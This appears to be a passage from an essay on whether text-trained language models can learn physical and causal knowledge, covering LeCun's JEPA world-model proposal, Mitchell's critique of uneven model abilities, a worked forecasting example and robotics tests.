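| The model lacks feedback from acting | People who only watched someone else's experiments identified fewer causes than people who chose their own | Practice will help more than reading about further experiments | On unfamiliar systems, a model that has only read does as well as one that has practised |

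Past results fit this scheme. A model could infer the answer to LeCun's table question from text, though he thought it was absent. The answers to Marcus's questions seem to have been hard but possible to learn from text, because a later text-trained model did better on them, although OpenAI may have changed more than the model's size. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 solved Rush Hour puzzles much better from coordinates than from pictures, so format was a large part of their problem, though in this case text was the better format.

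Evidence on whether models need feedback is mixed. The language model Chinchilla had learned only by predicting text, yet it could run simple experiments after seeing worked examples with explanations. This suggests that a model can experiment without practising first, but it doesn't show that reading is as good as practice for harder problems.

Animal colours are an example of how to use the first row. The blind adults in Kim and colleagues' study sorted animals much less accurately by colour than by shape, probably because people seldom mention an animal's ordinary colour. A text-trained model should therefore have the most trouble with obvious visual facts that people rarely state.

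A text-trained model would not necessarily have as much trouble with animal colours as a blind person does, because field guides and encyclopedias describe these colours for readers who have never seen the animals, and a model reads far more of these books than any person does. The human case suggests where a model's mistakes are likely to be concentrated, but not how many it will make.

To test the prediction, researchers could search a model's training text and pick fifty animals whose colours it rarely states. They would then train three models of the same design:

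- one on a modest amount of text
- one on ten times as much text of the same kind
- one on the modest amount of text plus images

Each model would sort the animals by colour, and the researchers would compare the results with sighted people's.

Suppose the first model's answers correlate with sighted people's at 0.35. If the information is absent from text, the second model should score about the same, while the third should do much better. If text contains the information but it is hard to learn, the second model should improve too.

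A forecaster can decide in advance how much the result should matter. Suppose she starts out thinking that the two explanations are equally likely. She expects the extra text to raise the correlation by at least 0.1 with a probability of 10% if the information is absent, and 70% if it is only costly. The second model then scores 0.50, a rise of 0.15. The probability that the information is absent becomes:

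(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125

Her confidence that the information is absent should fall from 50% to about 13%. If the score had not risen by at least 0.1, the same calculation would have given:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

These numbers are invented, but writing them down beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

She can also extrapolate from the result. If every tenfold increase in text adds 0.15, the model needs a hundred times as much text to get from 0.50 to 0.80. Developers already train large models on so much text that a hundred times more may not exist. So even if text could be enough in principle, there could be too little of it in practice, and training on images might then be the sensible solution.

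More than one limit can apply to the same task, so a forecaster should change one thing at a time. If a model gets images, a new format and practice all at once and then succeeds, nobody will know which it needed.

### LeCun's alternative

LeCun has spent years on a different way to train machines, mainly from video. In his conversation with Manyika, he describes a method called joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns a video clip into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses those numbers to predict the encoder's output for the next clip. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual outputs.

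This lets the system ignore details it cannot predict, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. LeCun and Manyika discuss the gas law, PV = nRT, as an example of the same idea. It relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas without including the position of any molecule.

This kind of training can easily fail through what researchers call collapse. If the encoder produces the same numbers for every clip, the predictor will always be right, but the system will have learned nothing. In his 2022 interview, LeCun described two ways to prevent this. One is to show the system pairs of different images and train it to give them different numbers. The other, which he preferred, is to train the encoder to preserve as much information as possible about its input.

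LeCun also wants the system to predict the effects of actions:

next state = f(current state, action)

Here *f* is the system's learned model of how the world works. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in this model and picks one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. NASA has long planned rocket trajectories in a similar way, but engineers usually write the model of the rocket themselves. LeCun wants machines to learn models of messier things, such as water, trees and people. His example is a teenager driving beside a cliff, who knows without trying it what would happen if they turned towards the edge.

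In 2022, he said that nobody had really succeeded in getting a machine to represent the visual world just by watching video. In 2026, he still says that the field needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". So his programme has yet to show that it can match what language models do. He was wrong about the table, but video may still be a much more efficient way to learn how objects move.

If a robot trained this way clears a table better than a language model, that won't prove that text lacks the necessary information, because LeCun's method changes the training data, the format and the role of actions. Researchers would need to train versions that each leave out one of these changes.

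A remark in the 2022 interview also weakens his case against text. He said that a machine could learn about causes by acting or by watching other agents act. If watching is enough, reading a detailed report of what someone did could sometimes be enough too, although most reports leave out a lot that an observer would see.

### Uneven abilities

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that models trained on language have oddly uneven abilities, and can fail at a problem that looks almost the same as one they have just solved. She still accepts that language contains an enormous amount of information about the physical and social world.

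One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because small kiwis still count, but someone who subtracts the five small ones gets 185. The models did substantially worse on these problems than on the originals.

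LeCun makes a similar complaint to Manyika. Developers can train a model on good answers to common questions, but they will always miss some unusual ones, and on those a system that seemed brilliant can suddenly look stupid. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

People's abilities can be very uneven too. S.A. could arrange pictures into a story, but could not tell from a sentence who had killed whom. Blind adults know the difference between peeking and staring, yet some think hippos have fur. Nobody would conclude that these people lack general intelligence.

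We can explain the gaps in the human cases. S.A. had damage to the language areas of his brain, and the blind adults had never seen a hippo. Someone who knows this can make a good guess about what else they will find difficult. It is much harder to guess from a model's other answers that mentioning five small kiwis will lead it to a wrong answer.

Mitchell's objection is especially important for forecasting because an average score doesn't predict how a model will do on a slightly different question. Researchers should also measure how far the score drops when they reword a problem or add irrelevant details. If that drop shrinks with each generation of models, the unevenness is probably temporary. If average scores rise but the drop stays the same, she is right that something more basic is missing.

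She also warns that benchmark scores rarely predict how useful a system will be in practice. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming questions published before its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. The Remote Labor Index is less open to this objection than most tests because it uses whole projects that someone needed done. One bizarre mistake can ruin a project, so the rise to 41.3% suggests that models have become more reliable as well as more knowledgeable.

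Mitchell's explanation for the unevenness is less convincing than her description of it. She says training on language alone won't be enough because people learn so differently from models, as curious beings who have bodies and care about what happens to them. The human cases can't test this, because everyone in them had a body and acted on the world. And a difference in how two systems learn doesn't by itself show that one will never learn what the other has.

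### Robots and physical skill

Text may matter least for physical skill. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, Yann LeCun said that machines could do things people find intellectually demanding but could not learn to clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher, as any ten-year-old can. He made the same point about driving, which he said teenagers learn in about twenty hours.

Anthropic has since said that its new models made "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" during testing, and *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) also highlights the improvement. But LeCun's point was partly about how little practice a child needs. A robot that became good at filling dishwashers only after a huge amount of training would not refute that.

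The human cases offer little help here, because none of these people learned a physical skill from words alone.

All four kinds of limit may affect a robot that has to pick up a wet glass. People rarely write down how tightly they grip one, and a model might need a great many indirect clues to infer it. Sentences are a clumsy way to control a continuous movement. The right grip also depends on feeling the glass begin to slip.

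The sufficiency claim is about reasoning, so a robot that drops a glass is not a counterexample. A robot that puts bowls in the dishwasher facing up is a better counterexample, because it has failed to work out that they will fill with dirty water.

Researchers could separate these problems by keeping the robot's cameras and arm controls the same and changing only the model that plans the steps. They would give a text-trained planner and a matched multimodal planner the same written description of the kitchen. If the robot did equally well with both, the multimodal planner's training on images would have made no difference, and any dropped glasses would probably be due to errors in perception or control. Text is likely to help most with deciding what to do and in what order, and least with the movements.
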